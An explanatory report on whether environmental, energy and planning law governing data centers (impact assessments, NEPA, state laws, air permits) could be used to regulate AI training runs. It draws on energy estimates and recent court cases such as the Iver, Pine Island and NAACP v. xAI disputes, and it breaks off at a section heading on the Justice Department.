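# Using the environmental footprint of data centers to regulate AI training

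## What does a large AI training run consume, and which laws does that touch?

A data center is a building or campus that houses networked computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Governments regulate data centers, like other heavy users of electricity, water and land, through environmental, energy and planning law. Some data centers train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the largest can draw as much power as a big city. Rules for the buildings therefore indirectly affect AI training. Whether governments could use those rules for AI safety, meaning to prevent harm from what the models can do rather than from the buildings, depends first on the physical resources training requires.

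### Training and inference

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers. To train it, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through the model and keeps adjusting the numbers until its outputs fit the patterns in the data. This computation, called a training run, often lasts weeks or months. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) puts a recent run for a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time) at around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. Developers finish in months because they use up to hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that each perform trillions of calculations a second.

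Inference, which follows training, means running the finished model to answer users. It uses much the same equipment as training. In *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025) describes the servers for the two jobs as similar. The same machines can train a model and later answer questions with it. Epoch AI groups together sites that experiment on, train and deploy models when it counts AI data centers, since the same buildings may do all three.

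Even within development, the run that produces the released model uses the smaller share of computing. Ostrovsky cites estimates for three developers (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai) in which final runs take less than a quarter of research computing, and the rest goes to experiments, dead ends and models that are never released. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI power was split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. By April 2026 Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a later IEA report, judged that the balance of energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference". They also complain that the companies that publish energy figures per query do not disclose how they will divide their planned capacity between uses, so outsiders cannot check either estimate closely.

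### Power, energy and water

Megawatts (MW) measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity, and gigawatt-hours (GWh) measure energy, the amount it uses over a period. Laws about data centers mostly set their thresholds in megawatts, while a training run's total consumption is measured in gigawatt-hours.

The largest AI data centers now have a capacity of around 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are estimates for the computers alone, without cooling. Epoch AI expects them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle's capacity might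 plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. A single training run may also draw less than a site's capacity, because the site may not run at full power or use all its machines for that run.

Single training runs are smaller than the sites, at least among runs for which estimates exist. The IEA estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 GPUs with a total power of about 22 MW, including cooling, and used 42.4 GWh over about 14 weeks. Epoch AI estimates 310 GWh for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It multiplies 246 million GPU hours by 700 watts per GPU, then by 2.03 for the rest of the server equipment, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 because machines in training rarely draw their maximum power. The GPU hours are the least certain of these figures because they rest on vague public statements by xAI. The IEA also gives 310 GWh, with a peak of 154 MW, for the largest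 model in its dataset, but this is poor corroboration because the IEA took that dataset from Epoch AI in March 2025, before Grok 4 came out.

Runs in late 2026 are probably larger. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the American electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, put the peak power of frontier runs at 100 to 150 MW and forecast that it would multiply by 2.2 to 2.9 each year, reaching 1,000 to 2,000 MW by 2028. At that rate, the paper's baseline of about 100 MW in early 2025 would grow to roughly 480 to 840 MW by early 2027. The forecast assumes that companies keep scaling up as they have since 2018, and EPRI did not model in detail whether the grid can supply the power.

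Training accounts for a small share of national and global electricity consumption. The IEA estimates that training all the large models developed between 2020 and early 2025 used 1,700 GWh, about 0.1% of what the world's data centers used in those years, though it offers the figure only as an order of magnitude. The local effects can be significant. According to EPRI, xAI's cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand. Ostrovsky reports that after the company installed gas turbines there, University of Tennessee researchers found a spike in nearby neighborhoods in nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory disease. Local effects like these offer a much stronger basis for applying environmental law to a training run than its contribution to climate change does.

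Water is the least certain quantity. Almost all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Operators can remove that heat by evaporating water or by blowing air over closed pipes ("dry" cooling), which uses very little water. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 consumed about 750 million litres, but the estimate doesn't use meter readings from the Memphis data center. Roughly three quarters of the total is water used at the data center, calculated from an average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, and the rest is water consumed by gas-fired power generation.

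The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports nearly the reverse proportion. It describes a forthcoming Harvard paper in which Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici estimate that 472 large US data centers account for about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three quarters of it for generating their electricity. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed power source and cooling system. The split also matters legally, because a permit for a data center's own water use doesn't cover the water that a distant power station evaporates to generate its electricity. Research on these estimates is only about a decade old. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) counts 31 large-scale studies since the first one in 2015.

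Operators can also design data centers to use much less water on site. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) projects that China's AI workloads will use 192 billion litres in 2028 if every site cools its liquid loops by evaporation, or about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. The paper argues that newer chips tolerate warmer cooling water, which makes dry systems practical and could keep AI from adding significantly to the burden on water resources. A water rule may therefore change how a company cools its machines without affecting the training.

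### A worked example: 100 MW for 90 days

A site that draws a constant 100 MW, cooling included, and gives all of it to one training run for 90 days (2,160 hours) uses 216 GWh. That is about five times the GPT-4 estimate and two thirds of the Grok 4 estimate. At the 84% load that the IEA uses, the total falls to about 181 GWh. With evaporative cooling, the site might consume 240 to 390 million litres of water at full power, based on the two rates above.

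The EU's reporting duties for data centers start at 500 kilowatts (0.5 MW). A US Senate bill to pause data-center building sets its threshold at 20 MW, and New York's threshold is 50 MW. The 100 MW example site exceeds all three, whether a law counts the power used by the whole site or only by the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, with 1.0 as the ideal. Spencer and Singh give a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. Even at 1.7, the computers alone would use 59 MW.

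A developer could stay under the 50 MW threshold by training more slowly. At 50 MW, the same 216 GWh takes 180 days, which EPRI gives as the longest disclosed duration among recent large models, for Falcon-180B. At 20 MW it takes 450 days, or almost 15 months, which is about the longest a run can usefully last. EPRI cites a 2022 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues which found that chips and methods improve so quickly that a run longer than 14 or 15 months does worse than one that starts later and ends on the same day. At the EU's threshold of 500 kilowatts, the run would take 49 years, so no developer can train on this scale at one site and stay under it.

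### Four kinds of footprint-based tool

A data center's footprint is its physical effects: electricity and water use, emissions, noise, heat and land use. A footprint-based tool is a legal duty or power that the footprint triggers, regardless of what the computers are doing. There are four main kinds of footprint-based tool.

- Assessment before approval. Many large projects need an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of their likely effects that the authority must have before it decides. An initial step, screening, settles whether a project needs the full study.

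- Operating permits. A site that burns gas for its own power usually needs a permit for the emissions, and one that takes water from a river or discharges into it may need another. Connection to the grid comes with its own terms. The conditions in these permits bind the operator for as long as the site runs.

- Pauses on building. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to a class of approvals or construction works, for instance all new data centers above a given size.

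- Reporting. Operators above a threshold must tell an authority, usually once a year, how much energy and water they use and how efficiently.

Assessments and moratoria work mainly before a site exists. Permits matter both before and during operation, and reporting mostly describes what has already happened.

### Site, run and model

All of these tools apply to a site, while AI safety is about a model. The training run connects the two, but it is tied to a place only while it lasts, and this gap is the central issue in using environmental footprint to regulate AI training.

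The gap is arguably narrow in practice. Frontier training needs a great deal of power, which is hard to hide and available in few places. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports and databases, then researches each one using satellite images, permit files and company disclosures. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing with just 86 sites. If the most dangerous models come from the largest runs, the laws that govern very large sites at least apply in the right places.

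A 100 MW site that only answers chatbot users has much the same footprint as a 100 MW site in the middle of a training run, so a rule that applies to one applies to both. Capability also doesn't track consumption very well. EPRI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models with around 10% of the computation used for similarly capable American ones. If energy fell in proportion, the example run would need about 22 GWh. A 10 MW site could deliver that in the same 90 days, and it would fall below both the Senate bill's threshold and New York's.

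The last difficulty is that developers can move a training run. They save copies of the partly trained model as they go and can resume from the latest one on another suitable cluster. They can also split a run across several sites. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas, and companies have shown that sites 15 to 50 miles apart can stay synchronized, although EPRI adds that delays between sites reduce efficiency and that the links need a lot of new fiber. Three 33 MW sites would be enough for the example run. Once training ends, the model is a file, so closing the data center where it was trained does not remove it.

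A footprint-based tool might serve three distinct purposes: preventing a site from being built, halting a site in operation, and learning about a training run.

Blocking a data center removes capacity for every training run it would have hosted, including harmless ones, and for years of inference. How much this slows a developer depends on what other capacity it owns or can rent and how fast it can build elsewhere. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. A developer has far fewer alternatives for a run that needs 1,000 MW, so a refusal or a long delay would set it back much more.

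To halt the example run at a site already in operation, an authority has to notice a breach, decide on it and, if the operator resists, get a court to enforce the decision, all within the run's 90 days. An order on day 60 would still stop the last third of the computation, unless the developer moved its latest saved copy of the model to another cluster and continued there. The order would also cut off any hospitals, businesses or other users that the same machines were serving, and any court would weigh that.

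A site's power and type of chip limit how much computation could have taken place there. A regulator could rule out a frontier run at a small site on that basis alone, but could learn little more about a run from its footprint. At full power all year, the example site would use 876 GWh whether 216 GWh went to training a new model or all of it went to inference. Electricity and water meters do not record how the computation was used or what the model can do, so the regulator would need that information from the developer.

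## Can an environmental impact assessment stop or delay a training site?

An environmental impact assessment can delay a data center for months or years, but it rarely stops one permanently. The permitting authority must study the project's likely effects before approving it, and must give reasons for its decision. In most legal systems, it may approve even a harmful project if it has done this properly. Opponents who go to court therefore usually argue that the authority studied too little or looked at the wrong things, and a judge who agrees sends the decision back to the authority.

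### From screening to remedy

The process begins when a developer asks a public authority for permission to build. The authority first screens the project by comparing it with a list of types and sizes. Some projects always need a full study. Many others need one only if the authority judges that significant effects are likely, and otherwise go through ordinary planning. Many disputes over data centers start at screening, because a developer whose project doesn't need a full study avoids most of what follows.

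If the project needs a full study, the authority sets its scope, meaning the effects, area and alternatives it must cover. Scope matters for data centers because much of the pollution and water use may occur at a power station many miles away. In Europe the developer prepares the study. Under US federal law the agency is responsible for it, although the applicant or a contractor often writes the draft. The study describes the site's current condition, predicts what the project will change, and proposes measures to avoid or reduce the harm (mitigation), such as quieter fans or a cooling system that uses less water.

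The authority publishes the study and invites comments, for at least 30 days in the EU. It must consider the comments but need not follow them. It then approves the project, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

Opponents can ask a court to review an approval, usually within a short period (six weeks for a planning permission in England). The judge checks whether the authority followed the procedure and had evidence for its conclusions. Building can continue during the review unless the court temporarily orders it to stop. Such an order is hard to get, according to *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases* (Anderson, 2026), written by a lawyer for the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy (MCEA), a nonprofit that has brought six data center cases. The opponent has to show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The court may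 also require a bond to cover the developer's losses if the opponent loses the case.

If the opponent wins, the court usually quashes (cancels) the approval. The authority can then reconsider the same application with a proper study and approve it again.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's EIA Directive, adopted in 2011 and amended in 2014, always requires an assessment for projects listed in Annex I. For the types listed in Annex II, member states screen projects to decide whether they need one, either case by case or by setting thresholds. Neither annex lists data centers, so authorities usually treat them as "industrial estate" or "urban development" projects under Annex II. The authority normally has 90 days after receiving the developer's information to make a screening decision.

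A site that generates its own power may face a stricter rule, because Annex I automatically requires a full assessment for power stations with a heat output of 300 MW or more. Gas turbines that turn 35% of their fuel's heat into electricity would need about 286 MW of heat to supply the 100 MW example site, just under the threshold. A site that drew 105 MW or more from the same turbines would need a full assessment.

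Member states cannot use thresholds to exempt harmful projects from assessment. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice held that a threshold based on size alone was unlawful, because a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. It also objected that Irish law let developers avoid assessment by splitting one large project into several small ones.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments. It would put time limits on the steps, give developers a single point of contact and combine assessments that several EU laws now require separately. Projects with significant effects would still need a study, so the main result for a data center would be a shorter wait.

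The UK kept the EU system when it left the EU. In England, the 2017 EIA regulations require screening for non-housing urban development on more than one hectare, and any large data center exceeds that. An authority that decides against a full assessment must state which mitigation measures it relied on, which matters because developers often promise measures at this stage to avoid a full assessment.

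The government made this kind of mistake at Iver in Buckinghamshire. Greystoke, a developer, wanted to build a 90 MW data center on a former landfill in the green belt, a ring of land around London where planning policy restricts building. The council refused twice, and the government overruled it in July 2025. The council and the planning inspectorate had both decided that the project needed no EIA after Greystoke gave assurances about air cooling and the local electricity supply, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government ‘blindly accepted’ Iver datacentre environmental assurances, it is claimed*.

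Foxglove, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology, and the charity Global Action Plan went to court in August 2025. The government conceded in January 2026. It had ruled out an EIA because of Greystoke's mitigation measures, but its permission did not require Greystoke to carry out all of them. The government's lawyers called this a "serious logical error". Greystoke continued to defend the permission. On 22 January the High Court allowed the claim to proceed on every ground, according to *Government admits to “serious error” as permission granted for legal case* (2026) by Leigh Day, the claimants' law firm.

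Another law firm, Gowling WLG, expected the court to quash the permission by consent, which would force the government to decide again. It thought the government would almost certainly refuse the project, and that Greystoke could lose two years or more. The delay is more plausible than the refusal, because Gowling WLG itself describes the concession as a failure of process, not a change of policy. A government that still wants data centers could approve this one after a full study.

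Developers can avoid this error cheaply by making their promises binding. In October 2026 the same council approved an Amazon data center nearby, despite concerns about its 27 backup generators. TechRadar's *'Need for data centres outweighs other considerations'* reports that a legal agreement requires Amazon to pay £600,382 to offset pollution and monitor the generators' emissions.

British planning reforms keep the duty to assess environmental impact but shorten disputes about it. Since January 2026, developers of nationally significant data centers have been able to seek consent from central government instead of a local council, according to WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026). Challenges to such consents now go straight to a hearing, and if the judge finds a claim "totally without merit", the claimant can't appeal. A challenge to a solar farm ended this way in four months, according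 to the developer's lawyers in Mondaq's *Project Nutcracker*. The reform would do little to help a developer whose opponents have a good case, as Greystoke's did.

### NEPA and federal approvals

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 covers only federal agencies. An agency must prepare an environmental impact statement before a "major federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. If it is unsure whether the effects are significant, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment. For classes of action that normally do little harm, it can use a "categorical exclusion" and write neither. Since 2023 the law has set deadlines of two years for a statement and one year for an assessment.

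A private company building on private land with local permits may never need a federal decision. NEPA applies if the site is on federal land, if the federal government pays for a substantial part of it, or if the builder needs a federal permit, such as one to fill wetlands. A federal air permit doesn't count, because Congress has exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA. A company can therefore install large gas turbines for a training cluster without a NEPA study of them.

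The Supreme Court narrowed NEPA further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). After a study of more than 3,600 pages, the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that licenses railways, had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court threw out the approval because the Board had not fully analyzed the additional drilling at one end of the line and the additional refining at the other. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five of them.

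His opinion treats NEPA as purely procedural, so an agency that has studied the harm may approve the project anyway. Judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how deep and how wide a study should go. The agency doesn't have to study the effects of other projects, even foreseeable ones, if they are separate in time or place from the one under review. A flaw in the study can justify canceling an approval only if there is reason to think a better study might have led the agency to say no. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on a narrower ground. They reasoned that the Board had no duty to study what other companies would do with the oil because it had no power to reject a railway for that reason.

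Suppose a 100 MW training site needs a federal permit to fill a wetland. After *Seven County*, the agency's environmental study can probably leave out a power station that a utility builds elsewhere to serve the site, along with the water the station evaporates. Some estimates attribute most of a data center's total water use to power stations, so a lawful study could omit most of it. Turbines on the site would be harder to leave out.

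In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure". It covers facilities that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data, so unlike a footprint-based tool, it depends partly on what the computers do. The order directs agencies to look for categorical exclusions that would fit such projects, to make federal land available, and to presume that a federal contribution of less than half a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. Batt (2026) points out in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom* that an executive order can't override an act of Congress and has no bearing on cases under state law. The order does influence how willing agencies are to take shortcuts.

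The government required no new environmental study for the first data center it approved on federal land. In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the land in the western United States, approved a solar farm with batteries on about 80 acres near Boulder City, Nevada. The company, Townsite Solar 2, later asked to build a data center there instead. Boise State Public Radio's *This city said no to data centers, but the feds approved* (2026) reports that, according to the city's appeal, the data center would demand three times as much power as Boulder City. BLM approved the change in June 2026 on the ground that the data center was "essentially like" the solar farm. Officials wrote that the approval complied with the executive order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *A legal shortcut greenlit a data center on public land*.

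Boulder City and the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a tribunal inside the department that also contains BLM. On 1 September the board suspended the approval. *Federal judge halts data center construction on Nevada public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that the board found BLM had probably violated NEPA, because an agency can use a study of one project in place of a study of another only if the two are substantially the same. The deference that *Seven County* requires was of little help to BLM, because it protects an agency's choices within a study, and BLM had not studied the data center at all.

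A modest harm was enough to justify the suspension. KTNV's *Interior Department pauses BLM's plans for proposed Boulder City data center* quotes the order, in which the board relied on the "aesthetic and recreational interests" of the environmental group's members at the site. The board held that this harm outweighed a temporary financial loss to Townsite, and that the public interest in building data centers quickly did not outweigh the benefits of a proper study.

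BLM withdrew the approval before the board gave a final ruling. According to KTNV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules*, BLM was reconsidering the project by early December and had at least 17 other applications for data centers on public land. Townsite has promised a comprehensive environmental review and still intends to build.

### State laws that reach private projects

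Some states have their own versions of NEPA, and several of these apply when a city or county approves a private project. For most data centers, these state laws matter more than NEPA. But Texas, home to OpenAI's Abilene site, and Tennessee, home to xAI's Memphis cluster, have no general law of this kind.

A few state laws go beyond procedure. Under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), an agency must adopt feasible measures to reduce significant harm, although it may still approve the project if it explains in writing why the benefits outweigh the remaining harm. Minnesota forbids approval of a project that is likely to pollute or destroy natural resources if a feasible and prudent alternative exists, and economic considerations alone cannot justify an exception. These rules come closer to a veto than anything in NEPA, but the recent data center rulings in both states were decided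 on procedural grounds.

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing planned a 950,000-square-foot data center complex next to homes in Imperial County, California, in the desert east of San Diego. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026) puts the complex's power demand at 330 MW, and the developer expected it to use 750,000 gallons (about 2.8 million litres) of water a day. The developer designed the project to meet local zoning rules so that it could build without a review under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA). CEQA covers only decisions in which officials exercise judgment, and it exempts "ministerial" permits, which officials must issue to anyone who meets fixed rules.

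In April 2026 the county approved a merger of several land parcels, which cleared the way for construction. The city of Imperial and the Sierra Club, a national environmental group, sued. KPBS's *Sierra Club sues Imperial County over approval of massive data center complex* (2026) reports that the Sierra Club's lawyer argued the county was breaking the project into small pieces to avoid review. Judge Brooks Anderholt agreed, writing that "before classifying individual permits, the agency must identify the CEQA project," and that the project was the whole complex.

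On 9 September, a judge overturned the merger for the Imperial County data center and ordered an environmental review of the entire project (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). The developer had told KPBS that stricter scrutiny could delay the project by months or years. The county had also passed a moratorium on data centers but repealed it in October under a court order (El Imparcial, 2026, *Tribunal ordena al Condado Imperial retirar moratoria para centros de datos*).

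**Pine Island, Minnesota.** Google's data center on 485 acres is the largest of the six projects and could require up to 2,700 MW, while the state's biggest power plant has a capacity of 1,700 MW. The city used a type of review that covers several possible developments for an area. It studied up to 3 million square feet of "general light industrial" or "technology center" space, without saying how much water or power a data center there would use. FOX 9's *Pine Island Google data center construction halted by court* reports that the city claimed it couldn't be more specific because the project had no end user, and that it later emerged that Google was the user.

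MCEA sued in October 2025. On 22 May 2026, weeks before construction was due to begin, Judge Patrick Biren found that MCEA was likely to win and stopped all work until the case ended. He set the bond at $2,000, the legal minimum. The builder, Ryan Companies, had estimated that delay could cost it $5 million or more, according to Engineering News-Record's *Judge's Order Halts Google Data Center Project in Minnesota*.

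The parties settled in October. The state's pollution control agency will supervise a new assessment of water, energy, noise and light, followed by a public comment period. MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026) reports that construction can't start until both the city and the agency approve a plan to mitigate the effects. The city's earlier approvals remain in force, and Ryan Companies called the settlement "a clear path forward". By agreeing to wait for approval of the mitigation plan, the developer gave the city and the agency a power to block the project that an ordinary assessment would not have.

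Some of MCEA's other cases went similarly. In Hermantown, where Google wants a site that needs at least 700 MW, the city agreed to redo its environmental study after MCEA sued, and expected this to take about seven months. In Lakeville, a judge dismissed the case because no developer was actively pursuing a data center, but he warned that the city's study might not be good enough for an actual data center proposal.

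Vantage, a data center company, is building a $15 billion campus for Oracle and OpenAI on 672 acres in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The first phase will need 1,300 MW. Wisconsin's environmental policy act requires a full impact statement for major state actions that significantly affect the environment, and the project needed state permits for wetlands, stormwater and air emissions. The Sierra Club says emails it obtained through a public records request show that Department of Natural Resources (DNR) staff first told Vantage it would need a full statement, then settled for a shorter analysis after Vantage complained that the requirement would "kill the project". The group sued the DNR in July 2026 (Urban Milwaukee, *Environmental Groups Sue DNR Over Port Washington Data Center Review*, 2026).

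By then builders had been working on the site around the clock since December 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The Sierra Club and the state settled in October, before any judge had ruled on whether the DNR broke the law. The settlement requires the DNR to review the effects of large data centers statewide by January 2028, at Vantage's expense, according to WUWM's *Wisconsin DNR ordered to review environmental impacts of data centers*. Wisconsin did not pause building, as New York did alongside its own statewide review. In late November, FOX6 News' *Port Washington data center* still described the campus as under construction.

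### What stops a project, and for how long

In the British and American approvals that were later undone, officials had studied either no data center at all or something other than the one the developer meant to build. A judge can easily see these errors because finding them doesn't require an opinion on how much water is too much. A dispute about whether a study was thorough enough is much harder to win, particularly under NEPA after *Seven County*.

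In 2020, residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, that was already short of water, challenged the approval of Google's planned $200 million data center there. In February 2024 an environmental court partly annulled the permit because the authorities had not considered how climate change would affect the aquifer that was to supply the cooling water. After four years of litigation, Google announced in September 2024 that it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

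Courts also reject many challenges. In Ireland, opponents of a €1.6 billion data center outside Ennis lost in the High Court, and in June 2026 the judge refused them leave to appeal. According to The Irish Times' *High Court green light for €1.6bn Ennis data centre* (2026), he found their proposed appeal rested on a "tendentious mischaracterisation" of his judgment. Other projects go ahead unchallenged. A developer at Slough announced in July 2026 that it could proceed with a 107 MW site after the six-week period for challenges, according to Tritax Big Box REIT's *Planning consent secured for 107MW data centre*.

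Timing seems to matter at least as much as the seriousness of the error. If the Sierra Club's account is right, Wisconsin's decision to drop a full study because the developer disliked it was as serious as any error in Minnesota. But MCEA sued nine months before the planned start of construction and won its order weeks before that date, while the Sierra Club sued seven months after building began. An order issued before construction mostly just delays the developer. Stopping a half-built campus would cost far more, and some of the environmental harm would already have happened.

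The length of the delay is harder to estimate because most of the cases are recent. The Pine Island project was delayed by three to four months, from its planned start in July to the settlement at the end of October. If its new assessment takes as long as Hermantown expected its own to take, construction could begin about a year late. Gowling WLG estimates a delay of two years or more for Buckinghamshire. The developers' own forecasts may be too high, because a company that opposes a study has reason to exaggerate what it will cost. Ryan Companies' $5 million figure is about 0.5% of the Pine Island project's reported $1 billion price, but it excludes whatever Google loses by getting its computers later.

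Most of these projects will probably proceed after a corrected study. Townsite and Ryan Companies have said they will go through the new reviews. A Sierra Club director in California said the group did not entirely oppose the Imperial County complex but wanted the county to analyze and mitigate its effects. A new study can still contribute to a refusal if it reveals a harm that officials did not know about, or if the government has changed by the time it is ready.

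Even a temporary delay could change what a training site is useful for. At the growth rate EPRI forecast, the largest training runs would need roughly five to eight times as much power after two years. A 100 MW site that could have hosted a frontier run when its developer applied would be far too small for one if it opened two years late, though it could still serve users or train smaller models. A delay at Pine Island could matter more, because its 2,700 MW is more than EPRI expects a single frontier run to need in 2028, and few sites are that large.

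None of the six disputes depended on whether the computers would train models or answer users. Whether an assessment could consider what a model does is a separate legal question. An assessment also happens too early to stop a particular training run, because once a site has a valid approval and is running, the authority has no general duty to assess it again when the operator starts training a new model.

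## Can air, power and water permits halt a computing cluster that is already running?

An operating permit governs a site every day it runs, whereas an environmental assessment ends when the authority makes its decision. A company that burns gas without the air permit it needs breaks the law again each day, and a court can order it to stop until it has one. Permits are therefore the best suited of the four kinds of footprint-based tool to halting a cluster in the middle of a training run.

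Permits also change who faces legal action. Opponents of an environmental study sue the authority that accepted it, but when a site runs without a permit or violates one, the regulator can act directly against the operator. Several US statutes also let private groups sue the operator, in what are known as citizen suits.

The permit case closest to frontier AI is *NAACP v. X.AI Corp.*, a dispute over the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus 2 data center. By early December 2026, the plaintiffs had defeated two attempts to have the case dismissed but had not yet won an order to stop the turbines.

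### How air permits work

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on certain pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan to meet those limits. Once EPA approves a state's plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit to build a new "stationary source" of these pollutants and another to operate it, with a short list of exemptions.

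Large sources face stricter federal rules. In an area that officially meets the air standards, a gas plant like the one in Southaven counts as "major" if it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The owner of a major plant must show by modeling that its emissions will not push the air over those standards. The plant must also meet an emission limit based on the best available control technology, meaning the largest reduction the permitting agency finds achievable after considering cost and energy use. A separate program for especially toxic pollutants, such as formaldehyde, has a threshold of 10 tons a year for any one of them.

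The state permitting agency can refuse a permit if air-quality modeling shows a breach of the standards, and it can limit emissions, fuel or hours of operation. Operating permits for major sources last up to five years, and the agency can reopen or revoke them for cause. All of these grounds concern emissions, so an agency could not lawfully refuse a permit because it disliked the AI model the electricity would train.

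Operators can avoid the strict rules by polluting less. The plaintiffs in the Southaven case estimated that its 27 turbines could emit about 3.4 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per megawatt. If the 100 MW example site made its own power with similar turbines, it could emit about 340 tons a year and would count as a major source. Mississippi has since issued a permit for a different gas plant on the same property, with a limit equivalent to about 0.35 tons per megawatt. At that rate, the example site would emit about 35 tons a year and would need only an ordinary state permit. A site that takes all its power from the grid needs air permits only for its backup generators.

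Permits work similarly in the EU and the UK, but enforcement relies more on regulators. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires a permit for burning fuel at sites with a total heat input of 50 MW or more, which the example site's turbines would far exceed. If a breach of the permit poses an immediate danger to health, the operation must stop until the site complies. England kept these rules. Its Environment Agency can suspend a permit where there is a risk of serious pollution, and running without a permit is a criminal offence. Residents in most of Europe can't enforce a permit against the operator as easily as Americans can. They usually ask the authority to act and go to court if it refuses.

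### The turbines at Southaven

Colossus 2 is in Memphis, Tennessee, and the gas plant that supplies it is about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a national civil rights organization, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), the companies installed 27 turbines at the plant between August and December 2025 without applying for any air permit. The turbines can generate at least 495 MW, about half the power that Epoch AI estimates the data center's computers need.

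The NAACP alleges three kinds of violation. The first is building and operating a stationary source without the permits that Mississippi's plan requires. The second is building a major source without the federal permit or the best available controls, since the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. The third concerns formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The plant could emit about 19 tons of it a year. The plaintiffs calculated these figures, and no court has tested them.

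A plaintiff in a citizen suit has to show a concrete injury, and the NAACP relies on injuries to members who live nearby. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. For most violations the plaintiff must also give the company, the state and EPA 60 days' notice, which leaves the government time to bring its own case. If EPA or the state sues and pursues the case diligently, the private suit can't go ahead. The NAACP sent its notice on 13 February, and neither EPA nor the state sued.

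In May, the NAACP asked for an order to stop the turbines while the case continued. Its lawyers said in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that xAI had added more unpermitted units since the notice. There were 59 by July, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

#### The "mobile source" defense

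xAI did ask the state before it installed the turbines. In July 2025 it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to run them without permits. The department replied that they were exempt, because each would stay on a flatbed trailer and remain on the site for less than twelve months. Mississippi's plan does exempt "mobile sources", a term that normally covers cars, trucks, trains and other machines that pollute as they move.

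The NAACP answered that a turbine on a trailer doesn't generate power while it travels. It pointed to a federal rule that treats a turbine as stationary if nothing propels it while it works, even if it is mounted on a vehicle so it can be moved. It also listed signs that the plant was permanent, including concrete pads, at least ten transformers and exhaust stacks about three stories high. As for the twelve months, the NAACP argued that Mississippi's plan has no exemption for temporary sources.

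On 30 October 2026, Chief Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court rejected xAI's defense. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that this view did not bind the court. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi adopted.

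Judge Brown's reading matters beyond Mississippi because trailer-mounted turbines are a quick way to power a cluster before a grid connection or permanent power plant is ready. Under that reading, a company that follows a friendly regulator's advice isn't legally safe, because a state can't waive a requirement in its own federally approved plan. Truthout notes that EPA had taken the position in January that such turbines were not exempt.

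#### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

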